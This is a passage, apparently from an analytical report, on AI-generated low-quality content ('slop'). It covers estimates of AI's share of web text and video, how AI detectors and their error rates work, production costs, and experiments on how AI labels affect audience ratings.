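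Kommers and colleagues add that critics are bad at recognising which popular work will last. In 1939 the art critic Clement Greenberg condemned kitsch, by which he meant formulaic commercial culture, as a parasite on genuine culture. His examples included the songs of Tin Pan Alley, New York's music-publishing trade, and the illustrations of Norman Rockwell. Many of those songs now belong to the Great American Songbook, and a museum is devoted to Rockwell's work. Kommers and colleagues answer the objection that AI slop is uniquely bad by saying that Greenberg thought the same about kitsch.

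It's a good warning against confident dismissal, but a poor forecast. Much of what critics dismissed never won admiration later, and the songbook contains only a small part of what Tin Pan Alley published. The admiration took decades, so a prediction based on it can't be proved wrong any time soon. An earlier sign would be people returning to particular AI works a year or two later, or imitating them.

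### The case that the precedents don't apply

Panda hurt Demand Media because the company paid for its articles. If it expected 2,600 views for a $20 article and Google took away 40% of them, the article lost money, and it made sense to stop ordering more. At the same advertising rates, an article that costs one cent breaks even after a single view and would still be profitable if a filter removed 99.9% of those views. Filters could hide such articles but would no longer discourage people from making them. Platforms would have to discourage them in some other way, such as by closing accounts or refusing to pay small channels.

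AI has also made low-quality material harder to spot. Previously, good grammar or a detailed illustration usually meant that someone had made an effort, so readers could reject the worst material at a glance. Now they may have to read most of a report before they discover that it has no point. Willison (2026) quotes a definition of slop as something that "takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce", from a person who had been receiving unedited AI output from a colleague. Content farms also wasted some of readers' time, as Kedrosky found with his dishwasher, but they had to pay writers.

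People can mistake fakes of real events for the real thing, a problem that Tin Pan Alley did not raise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants in one study mistook AI-written text for human writing 77% of the time, and listeners in another mistook AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time. Someone who assumed that everything was human would get every AI sample wrong, so these figures may partly reflect how trusting people are. They are still a concern, because people are presumably at least as trusting when nobody is testing them.

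Wiblin raised the objection to Schick that Photoshop had not caused chaos and that people would learn to believe only recordings from sources they trusted. Schick replied that AI fakes were more realistic, that anyone could make them, and that they included voices and moving pictures. She also worried that once people know anything can be faked, a politician caught on camera can claim that a genuine recording is fake. DiResta pointed out that people accept special effects in films but are scandalized by altered photographs in the news. The precedents from entertainment may therefore apply to AI videos of talking cats but not to AI footage of a war.

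The unpredictability that Crawford welcomes also helps spammers. One reader who replied to him had found a channel that posted about ten videos a day of invented episodes of *The Simpsons*, mostly about Elon Musk visiting Springfield. Nearly all flopped, but an occasional one drew hundreds of thousands of views. Other readers asked what the winning videos are best at. If a feed promotes whichever of a thousand clips holds people longest, the extra attempts will produce a more gripping clip, which may be no better in any other way.

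### Observations that would separate the predictions

If AI work gets few views, filters may have hidden it, or people may have seen it and moved on, so a fair test must measure how often it was shown as well as how often it was watched. People can't both ignore AI work and keep watching it unless a few hits get nearly all the views and the rest get almost none.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
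|---|---|---|
| Filters will catch up | Slop's share of what platforms show people falls while its share of uploads rises | Both shares rise together |
| People will complain and keep watching | People who say they dislike AI clips stay with them after learning how they were made | They skip the clips, leave the platform or pay to avoid them |
| Extra supply will be mostly ignored | Most AI works get almost no audience, even when platforms show them to people | AI's share of viewing approaches its share of new works |
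| More attempts will yield more good works | The 10th and 100th best new works improve, in the opinion of people who don't know how they were made | Those works stay the same or get worse |
| The precedents will fail | Producers keep uploading after a platform demotes them, established makers earn less and make less, and people reject more genuine recordings as fake | Demoted producers cut their output, as Demand Media did, while makers' incomes and trust in genuine recordings hold up |

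## 2022–2026: How much AI-generated material there is and who makes it

The predictions about AI material concerned its share of what producers make, of what platforms show, and of people's viewing time. Researchers have measured its share of production many times, and its share of what platforms show in a few places. Measuring its share of viewing time would require records that platforms don't share, so most available figures don't show whether people watch AI material or scroll past it.

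### How AI detectors work, and what their errors do to a percentage

Nearly every estimate for text relies on AI detectors, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, because models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Binoculars, a free detector, measures how poorly one model predicts a text and compares that with how poorly it predicts a second model's guesses about the same text. This partly corrects for unusual subjects. Other detectors, such as Pangram, are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing.

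Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial AI-text detectors in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 passages written by humans before ChatGPT, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught almost everything that AI models wrote from a simple prompt. But when the models were given five passages by one author to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

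Suppose that p is the true share of AI pages, s is the share of those that a detector catches, and f is the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that a free version of Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text and wrongly flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022. With those error rates, a survey would give these results:

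| True AI share | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 7.9% |
| 24% | 20.7% |
| 50% | 38.3% |

The detector's estimate is too high when the true AI share, p, is small and too low when it is large. The two kinds of error cancel when p is about 14%. Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the formula for p. The false positive rate is fairly easy to measure, because pages from before 2022 contain hardly any AI text. But it varies a lot, and the same detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

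AI-generated text that detectors miss is harder to count, because models keep changing. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars, a free detector, to look for websites that were mostly machine-written. The method worked on test sites generated in 2025 with the commercial site builder Wix. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, the method missed all 67 new test sites made with it. It also missed every test site made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's paid detector caught all the new Wix sites but cost more than 300 times as much, so large surveys tend to use free detectors and undercount the newest material.

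Correcting for a detector's error rate in this way can make an average across many texts more accurate, but it can't show whether a particular text was AI-generated. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

### A quarter of the web, or a tenth

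Visokay and colleagues drew 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for detector errors, they estimate that 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

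Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used the same archive and free detector and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. The comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues, for pages solely in English, is 33%, more than three times as high. Pew did not correct for AI pages the detector missed, but that can't account for the gap. If the detector caught 72% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, correction would raise Pew's figure to about 13%. The detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI pages for the corrected figure to reach 33%.

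The two teams probably used different thresholds for counting a page as AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues' version of the detector flagged 4.5% of older English-language pages, while Pew's flagged about 1%, so the former was evidently set to react to weaker signs. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with very little text. Writing that a person asked a chatbot to tidy up may count in one survey and not in the other. Visokay and colleagues' narrow range of 22.9% to 24.4% covers uncertainty about detector errors but not the choice of threshold.

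Both surveys mix old pages with new. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Pew's share rises to over a third. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, looked only at newly published work. It averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl. Articles written mainly by AI were 36% of the total a year after ChatGPT's release and have stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) took the plateau as a sign that AI had not driven people off the web.

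The plateau may partly reflect AI articles that detectors missed. Graphite found that its detectors missed under 2% of AI articles on average, but it tested them on articles that models had written from a summary, without imitating anyone's style. If producers have learned to prompt more carefully, the true share could still be rising. AI's share of new articles could also level off while its share of all pages keeps growing, because so many existing pages date from before 2022. That wouldn't explain why growth has sped up, but AI may have been spreading to shops and company sites, which Graphite did not count.

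Some newspapers and other paywalled sites block Common Crawl, as Axios noted when Graphite published an earlier version of its study, so people may write more of the web than any of these surveys suggest. Even Graphite's 50% is far below the 90% forecast for 2026 that Europol repeated, at least for text.

Not all of this material is slop. The least-linked sites, which accounted for about four-fifths of the growth that Visokay and colleagues found, include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. A roofer who uses a chatbot to describe his services isn't pushing unwanted content on anyone. AI text was much less common on government and university sites (about 6%) than on .com sites (29.5%). It was also less common in newspapers. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American papers in the summer of 2025, which detected AI text in roughly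 9% of the articles, mostly in small local outlets.

Social media posts may contain more AI-generated text. Cui (2026) reports in *Scrolling through ghosts* that a GPTZero tool flagged as AI-generated over 18% of the 43 million posts it had scanned since mid-July, and 42% of those on LinkedIn. GPTZero sells AI detection, so it has a reason to publicise high numbers, and posts are often too short for detectors to judge well.

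### What search engines show

The share of AI pages in search results is closer to what people encounter than the share in an archive, because an archived page may have no readers. He and Govindan ran 10,000 Bing searches between February and August 2025, using titles from the how-to site wikiHow as queries, the same kind of question eHow used to answer. They examined 15 pages from each site they could classify. Judging whole sites reduced the false-positive rate to 0.12%, although one archived site they wrongly flagged contained the Bible, which language models can reproduce almost word for word.

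Of the sites in Bing's results, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and 44% of the searches had at least one such site in the top ten. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites, so Bing was doing little to push them down.

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that AI had generated 14% of the articles ranking in Google. Graphite contrasts this with the half of new articles that AI generates, and concludes that AI-generated articles do badly in search. It thinks this is why publishers stopped increasing the share of articles they generate with AI.

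The comparison is biased against AI articles because search results include many articles from before ChatGPT. If 72% of the ranking articles were that old, AI would have written half of the remaining 28%, the same as its share of new articles, and Google would not be filtering it. An earlier study, Graphite's *AI Content & Search*, offers somewhat better evidence of filtering, since pages with more AI text ranked lower. But older pages have had longer to collect links, so age could explain some of that too. A fair test would compare human and AI articles published in the same month on the same subject.

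### AI video on YouTube and TikTok

Nobody has sampled video as thoroughly as Common Crawl allows for text. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, estimate that people generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos a year. They measured two services themselves. They followed the public feed of OpenAI's Sora for 54 days before it closed and found that it was adding videos at a rate of 22 million a year. A counter on the homepage of HeyGen, another video generator, was rising at a rate of 111 million a year. The rest of the estimate is based on company announcements, including 3.8 billion videos for Grok Imagine.

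Many of these clips are never shared. If people posted all 6.2 billion as YouTube Shorts and each got one view, they would make up less than 0.01% of a year's views at the 200 billion a day that YouTube reports. The clips would take up a noticeable part of people's time only if a few of them were extremely popular.

In October 2025, the video-software company Kapwing examined the 100 top trending YouTube channels in each country, about 15,000 in all. Of these, 278 carried only AI slop, according to *Going down the tubes*, a Guardian report on the research (Down, 2025). Together, those channels had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated income of $117 million a year.

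That is 1.9% of the leading channels. The 63 billion views are the slop channels' lifetime total, and by August 2026 YouTube was reporting as many Shorts views every seven and a half hours. But the total leaves out slop channels that did not reach a national top 100 and channels that mix AI clips with other videos, so it can't be used to estimate slop's share of viewing, even roughly.

The income figures in Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* are guesses from Social Blade, which multiplies a channel's views by an average rate. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, had 2.07 billion views and an estimated income of $4.25 million a year. A South Korean channel in which cute pets defeat wild animals had 2.02 billion views and an estimated $4.04 million a year. Both estimates work out to about $2 per thousand views, although advertisers pay different prices in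 different countries. Kapwing also did not know whether the channels were in YouTube's payment scheme.

#### Fresh-account tests

Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account, with no viewing history to shape the recommendations, and scrolled through the first 500 Shorts. AI had generated 104 of them, or 21%. Kapwing classed 165, or 33%, as "brainrot", meaning compulsive nonsense that is often but not always AI-made. In May 2026 it did the same on TikTok. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* counted 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59%, as slop.

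These tests measure what a platform shows, which makes them more relevant to viewers than a count of uploads. If the 500 videos were independent draws, chance would move each result by only about four percentage points. But each test used one account, and a feed responds to what its user does. If a researcher lingers on a clip to work out whether it is AI, the software may recommend more like it, as it would for someone who enjoys such clips. YouTube showed Kapwing's account no slop or brainrot in the first 16 videos, while TikTok started with an AI clip. Using a dozen accounts on each platform would have shown how much of the difference was due to chance.

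Kapwing's definitions are also loose. It defines slop as careless and low-quality, but on TikTok it counted any video with obvious AI visuals, plus poor compilations with AI scripts and voices, so its 59% is closer to the share of AI-made videos than the share of low-quality ones. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* points out that Kapwing has a commercial interest in human-made content and that its reviewers' judgements were subjective. Kapwing's tests are also not a reliable basis for concluding that TikTok has three times as much slop as YouTube, because they were run seven months apart, while video generators were improving quickly.

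#### Independent checks

The closest thing to an independent audit came from the non-profit AI Forensics. In June 2025, for *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) used new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland to search TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags, including #health, #history and #trump. Two people independently checked the top 30 results of each search for AI images or video, without seeing captions or AI labels. After practising on a first batch, they disagreed about 4% of the time. About a quarter of the TikTok results and under 5% of the Instagram results contained AI images or video.

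AI Forensics chose some subjects because AI fakes about them had already gone viral, which probably raised the share it found. It also searched for hashtags instead of scrolling, so its audit can't confirm Kapwing's 59%. The audit does support another part of Kapwing's TikTok study, in which staff checked 10,742 videos on the pages of popular tags. They judged about a third of the health and history videos to be slop, not far above what AI Forensics had found a year earlier. The share was under 2% for fitness, music and fashion, so people with different interests could have quite different impressions of TikTok.

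Children's videos had the highest share of AI content, at 57%. Only three of the 100 videos Kapwing checked under #cartoonkids were human-made. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes a similar test on YouTube. Reporters played a video from a popular children's channel, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. In one session that began with a CoComelon song, more than 40% of the videos seemed to contain AI visuals. The Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos over several weeks but gives a percentage only for that session, which may have been unusually bad.

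None of these tests recorded how long ordinary users watched. The Hungarian technology site HWSW reports that AI material makes up as much as 44% of uploads on some platforms but a much smaller share of plays, in *Hiába több az AI-tartalom, ha a figyelmünk korlátozott* ("More AI content is no use if our attention is limited"). Upload figures are therefore a poor substitute for data on viewing time.

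### What it costs to make

Research by He and Govindan gives a rough price for machine-written pages. To test their method, they had eight language models rewrite the pages of 1,172 websites on a budget of $300. At 15 pages a site, that is about 1.7 cents a page, compared with the $15 Demand Media usually paid a freelancer for an article. The 1.7 cents excludes web hosting and setup time.

They also found a business working on this scale, made up of eighteen sites that sent their advertising income to the same Google account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI portrait. Together the sites had over 290,000 posts, which would have cost about $4.4 million at Demand's usual rate and about $5,000 at 1.7 cents each. At its 2010 pace, Demand would have taken 51 days to produce that many.

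Many operators had bought or revived old web addresses, presumably because search engines had already indexed them. HackySackGame.com showed only a placeholder page in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries. Another group of 32 identical-looking sites carried no advertising. Much like the link farms of the 2000s, they linked to websites that pay a Russian network to improve their search rankings.

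Mostly machine-written sites were less likely than others to ask for subscriptions or donations (3% versus 9%) or to use tools for building a regular readership. They rely on visitors who arrive once from a search, as eHow mostly did.

Video takes more work. MPR News (2025) carried an NPR interview with a student named Garilao, who makes comic AI videos for YouTube. He thinks of a story, has ChatGPT draw the characters, animates them with a generator called Kling and edits the result. The whole process takes one or two hours. Spangler earned about $9 an hour writing for Demand Media in 2010. At that wage, one of Garilao's videos costs $9 to $18 in labour, hardly less than an eHow article.

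Unlike Demand's writers, who were paid a flat fee, Garilao gets a share of the advertising income, so he earns more from a hit. In his best month, May 2025, he made $9,000, more than he could expect to earn in a year in an entry-level job after graduating. A sum that would be unremarkable for an American video studio can therefore draw in many people elsewhere, as Facebook's payments did in Myanmar.

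### Many attempts at one hit

Other producers save labour by making many videos with little attention to each. Stanusch and colleagues call this "brute force", as in opening a combination lock by trying every number. In the TikTok results they examined, accounts devoted mainly to automated AI content had posted over 80% of the AI material.

In a discussion published by Brookings (2026), an American think tank, a speaker recalled that a New York Times reporter had found YouTube videos teaching people how to make money from children's attention. The videos recommended "faceless" content about animals and nursery rhymes, in which the producer never appears, and advised viewers to "make them at scale and something will trend". Many producers of the keyword videos that Bridle described in 2017 followed the same reasoning, but they needed animators or at least stock characters.

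A channel can succeed without posting a huge number of videos. The South Korean pet channel reached 2.02 billion views with 140 videos, an average of over 14 million each. Bandar Apna Dost had more than 500 videos, many of them variations on the same scene. Both channels appear to have found something that worked and repeated it, which takes fewer attempts than posting at random.

Some producers do not seem cynical. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan, told the New York Times that making AI animal songs for children had become her full-time job. When the reporters asked whether the effects might distract children, she said television channels used them too.

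Others follow the news. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found 26 YouTube channels using AI slop and false claims to profit from the trial of the rapper Sean "Diddy" Combs. One of them, Pak Gov Update, put invented celebrity quotations on its thumbnails. One of its videos, nearly half an hour long, got 113,000 views but contained no new information from the star named in its title. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels with synthetic newsreaders. The channels mixed ordinary political commentary with invented events, including destruction.

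Li and Banks note that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram fund slop through their payments to creators while building AI tools that make it easier to produce. YouTube's chief executive said that over one million channels on the platform used AI tools in December 2025, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026). YouTube removed five children's channels from its payment scheme after the New York Times sent them to the company as examples.

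The typical producer's earnings are unknown. Kapwing estimates that the channels on its list earn an average of about $420,000 a year, but it chose them because they were already popular, and the figure Garilao gave was for his best month. Producers who fail to find an audience are unlikely to give interviews or sell courses.

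## 2022–2026: How people judge AI-made work when they know and when they do not

Counts of AI articles and videos don't show whether people like them. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested this in two ways, and the results can look contradictory.

In a label experiment, everyone reads or watches the same work, but researchers tell some people that a person made it and others that an AI did. Only the label varies, so any difference in the ratings comes from it. For the same reason, the design can't show whether AI work is any good, as Manav Raj, who has run 16 of these experiments, acknowledged in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), these experiments usually use only human-made works, which means many participants who rated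 "AI" works saw only human-made ones.

In a blind comparison, people rate AI and human works, or choose between them, without being told who made which. The ratings reflect the works themselves, though people may still guess at the makers. The result depends on which works the researchers pick, since a careless AI picture would lose to a good painting but might beat a bad one.

Suppose readers rate two stories out of seven, with these invented averages:

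| | Readers believe a person wrote it | Readers believe an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| AI story | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Human story | 4.8 | 4.5 |

In a label experiment, the AI label would lower either story's score by 0.3 points. In a blind comparison where readers assumed that people had written everything, the AI story would score 0.2 points higher than the human one. With accurate labels on both, the AI story would score 4.7 and the human one 4.8. People can therefore mark writing down for being AI-made and still prefer AI writing when they don't know AI wrote it.

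*The human-authorship halo* (2025) used both designs on the same texts. The texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in many styles, and from GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. Evaluators chose between the two versions without labels, with correct labels and with the labels swapped.

### The same work under different labels

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, tested how an AI label affects ratings of creative writing, mostly short poems and stories by ChatGPT. Its 16 experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024 and had 27,491 American participants. *The authenticity penalty*, a magazine summary, reports that the label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, or 0.24 standard deviations, and that the effect was significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen reader who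 believed a person wrote the text would rate it higher than a randomly chosen reader who believed AI wrote it about 57% of the time. An experiment would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty this small, so a single experiment can easily miss it.

Nothing the researchers tried consistently changed the penalty. According to the paper's *Online Appendix*, they replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots, asked people to judge coherence instead of artistry, and had them read about AI's impressive emotional abilities beforehand. In other experiments they gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. The last experiment used five prize-winning stories by human writers, and readers who believed an AI had written them still rated them 0.39 points lower for appeal.

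A broader meta-analysis, posted online under the heading *Descriptive Statistics*, combined 440 results on how people respond to AI in any field, including medicine and investing. The average penalty was 0.21 standard deviations overall and 0.18 for entertainment and lifestyle. It fell from 0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards, which suggests that people may be getting used to AI. But the newest studies date from 2023, so few of the studies can have involved generated stories or videos. The penalty that Raj and colleagues found did not shrink over the 15 months of their study.

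The evidence from social media is less consistent. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) studied TikTok after it introduced AI labels and also ran eight experiments, reported in *Made with AI*. The TikTok data covered about 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts, and labelled posts got 7% to 8% fewer likes, according to *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* in the newsletter Science Says. Labelled posts may differ from others in ways the data don't record, but labels also lowered engagement in the experiments, where the researchers controlled which content was labelled.

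*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* reports two experiments, with 325 and 371 people, in which participants looked at Instagram profiles. Engagement fell more when the pictures were labelled as AI-generated than when they were labelled as AI-enhanced. The fall was larger for emotional posts, according to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*. But in a 2025 experiment with 911 people, described in Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, labels helped participants recognise AI material without significantly changing how likely they were to like, comment or share.

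In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants rated AI images under labels with three levels of detail. More detailed labels did not reduce engagement. Every image had a label, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to unlabeled images.

### Blind comparisons of writing

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI passages of up to 450 words that imitated 50 prize-winning authors. Writers from leading American postgraduate programmes wrote the human passages. The judges were 28 readers with the same kind of training and 516 college-educated general readers.

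GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first worked from the same instructions as the human writers. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning that they trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 authors. They report odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds ratio is

(p / (1 − p))²

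because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. For writing quality, the trained readers' ratio of 0.13 for prompted models means that they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. Converting the other ratios gives these results:

| How the AI passage was made | Trained readers chose it | General readers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 27% | 57% |
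| ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The 57% is an average across general readers whose tastes differed widely. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 when judging the prompted passages, while the trained readers scored 0.41. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a similar split in other research, where lay readers often preferred AI texts but critics ranked the novelist Patricio Pron's stories above GPT-4's.

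The prompted passages are a fairer sample of slop than the fine-tuned ones because they are closer to what a content farm would publish. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, which is very little for a novel but far more than a content farm spends on a page. General readers still slightly preferred the prompted passages to work by trained writers. Those writers were imitating somebody else, though, and might have done better in their own style. The models date from 2024, so newer ones might also do better.

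### Blind comparisons of pictures and music

In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures and asked which were made by people and which by AI. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people in *Beauty Is Human*. Respondents got 60.6% right on average, compared with 50% for guessing. AI pictures made up 52% of the set (26 of 50) and 55.6% of the favourites people named, so respondents were at least as likely to choose an AI picture as a human one.

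The human pictures were well-regarded works, some of them by Renaissance painters. But the AI pictures came from people who make AI art, and the organiser had removed any with obvious faults such as malformed hands. The test shows what careful users could do with the generators of 2024, but not that people would like a feed full of AI images like Shrimp Jesus.

Among the 1,106 respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% named an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did believed that a person had made it.

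More generally, people judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was about the same for AI and human pictures. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Respondents named their favourites after judging all the pictures, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

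In an earlier poetry experiment, which Chen and colleagues reanalysed, the 230 participants instead rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point out of seven they gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a person wrote it. This suggests that enjoyment shapes the guess, although readers may already have suspected who wrote a poem while reading it. The AI poems came from ChatGPT 3.5, a weak model by later standards, and still got higher ratings than poems by Shakespeare, Dickinson and three other poets.

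People who mistake good AI pictures for human work will notice AI mainly when it is bad. They can honestly say that all the AI art they have seen is poor, and seeing more good AI work won't correct them unless someone tells them that AI made it.

The evidence on music is more limited. In an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, two groups of about 150 listeners heard excerpts by human composers and guessed whether a person or an AI had composed each one. They liked excerpts less when they thought an AI had composed them. Because every excerpt was by a person, the experiment can only address suspected AI authorship, and can't show how listeners would rate AI music in a blind test.

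### Why the label lowers ratings

One explanation is that people value effort and assume AI work took none. Raj and colleagues asked readers how much effort they thought had gone into a text. When the analysis adjusted for their answers, the penalty disappeared or even reversed, but the same happened when it adjusted for answers about authenticity and emotion. Someone who dislikes a story may mark it down on every question, so this kind of analysis can't establish which belief came first.

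A better test of the effort explanation is to change how much effort people perceive. In experiments by Carney and colleagues, people felt less connected to the creators of labelled posts, partly because they thought those creators had made less effort. The effect disappeared when the label mentioned Photoshop's neural filters, which sound harder to use. This supports the effort explanation, though a label that names an editing tool also implies that a person made the original picture.

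Another explanation is that people want a person behind the work, however much effort it took. Raj and colleagues found that perceived authenticity could account for the penalty in every experiment where they measured it. Telling some readers that a person had written a prize-winning story with AI's help lowered its appeal by 0.390 points, compared with 0.393 when readers thought AI had done everything. If people wanted a human author or some human effort, the joint work should have done better, unless they assumed that the human had barely contributed. The Instagram experiments, however, found a smaller penalty for AI-enhanced pictures, so people may be more tolerant of AI help with pictures than with fiction.

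MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that AI labels did more harm to advertisements for handmade products and less to those that emphasised the efficiency of machines. People who buy a handmade bowl are partly paying for someone's work, so they have good reason to mind if a machine did it.

The third explanation is that people suspect deception. An earlier version of *Made with AI* ruled out concerns about manipulation as the cause of the fall in engagement. That makes sense for entertainment, but suspicion matters more when people need something to be true. In an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people, readers placed less trust in the supposed AI profiles only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects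 beyond that.

People may distrust the person using AI as well as the work. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), this happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Readers responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money, but they still trusted publishers more when the images were photographs.

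Effort and the wish for a human maker seem to explain these results better than suspicion does, at least for stories and entertainment. Researchers could test the role of effort directly by telling some people that an AI picture took a month of work and others that it took a minute. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* lists the effect of information about time and effort as an open question.

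### What people say in polls and on Reddit

Most people say they want to know when AI is involved. In a 2025 survey by Pew Research Center, 76% of American adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell AI material from human work, but only 12% felt extremely or very confident that they could, according to Sherlock Communications. In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries that year, 79% agreed that companies using AI should have to disclose it.

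The low confidence is justified. Chen and colleagues cite a test of 3,002 people in three countries in which most participants were guessing whether images, recordings and texts came from people or machines. Support for labels is harder to interpret, because agreeing that companies should disclose AI takes no effort and doesn't show that anyone would read the notice or stop watching because of it.

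Reddit posts show what people complain about without a pollster's questions. Li and Banks sorted their 516 posts and comments into four overlapping themes:

| Theme | Posts and comments | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the material | 305 | Fused bodies, cruelty, nonsensical plots, falsehoods |
| Platforms pushing it on people | 110 | Repetitive feeds, controls that don't work |
| Resistance | 103 | Blaming creators, blocking, cancelling subscriptions |
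| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoyment, nostalgia for the older internet |

Some of the complaints match the experiments on effort. One user who had compared AI slop with the Elsagate videos reluctantly agreed that Elsagate had "artistry and effort". Another liked the message of an AI picture but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Users also said that platforms kept showing them slop after they had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history. Ratings of single works cannot measure this problem.

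Most of the people who enjoyed slop knew what it was. One praised a favourite kind in which everything turns into an insane disaster. Others argued that what they liked was too good to count as slop. If people stop using the word for AI videos they enjoy, a search for "AI slop" will mostly find complaints about the other videos.

The forums were about either AI failures or the platforms where slop is common, so these totals can't show whether objectors outnumber people who enjoy slop or don't care. One researcher did the initial sorting and the other reviewed it.

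### Do the experiments predict what people watch?

Many AI videos in a feed carry no label. According to Li and Banks, TikTok, YouTube and Meta require one only when a video looks realistic enough to deceive people, so the melodrama about the ginger cat wouldn't need one. Labels can also be easy to miss. YouTube usually puts its notice in the description panel, and Meta puts the notice for AI-edited posts in a menu, according to Gulf News' *An AI wrote this (sort of)*.

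Creators can also leave the label off. a16z's *Your favorite creator isn't real. Does it matter?* describes inventing an influencer called Janie and posting her videos on TikTok without a label, which broke the platform's rules. The writer avoided one video generator partly because it came from TikTok's owner, which made TikTok more likely to recognise its output.

Viewers can tell without a label that a cat in a dress is AI-made, so the label experiments may be a reasonable guide to how they treat it. The blind comparisons are more relevant to a realistic video like Janie's, because people who enjoy it will probably assume she exists. Labelling only some AI videos could strengthen that assumption. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes research on warning labels which found that when some items carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones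 more credible, even after someone explains the labelling policy to them.

The label seems to affect what people do as well as what they say. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports that disclosing that an influencer was AI reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched for three seconds in a field experiment with over 1.8 million consumers. The experiment is closer to ordinary scrolling than a questionnaire is, though three seconds of viewing shows only that a video caught someone's attention.

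In a small test of willingness to pay, Raj and colleagues asked readers to give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece. The AI label made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that people pay as readily for AI writing as for human writing, because the label also had no significant effect on appeal in that experiment unless the researchers gave the AI a human persona as well.

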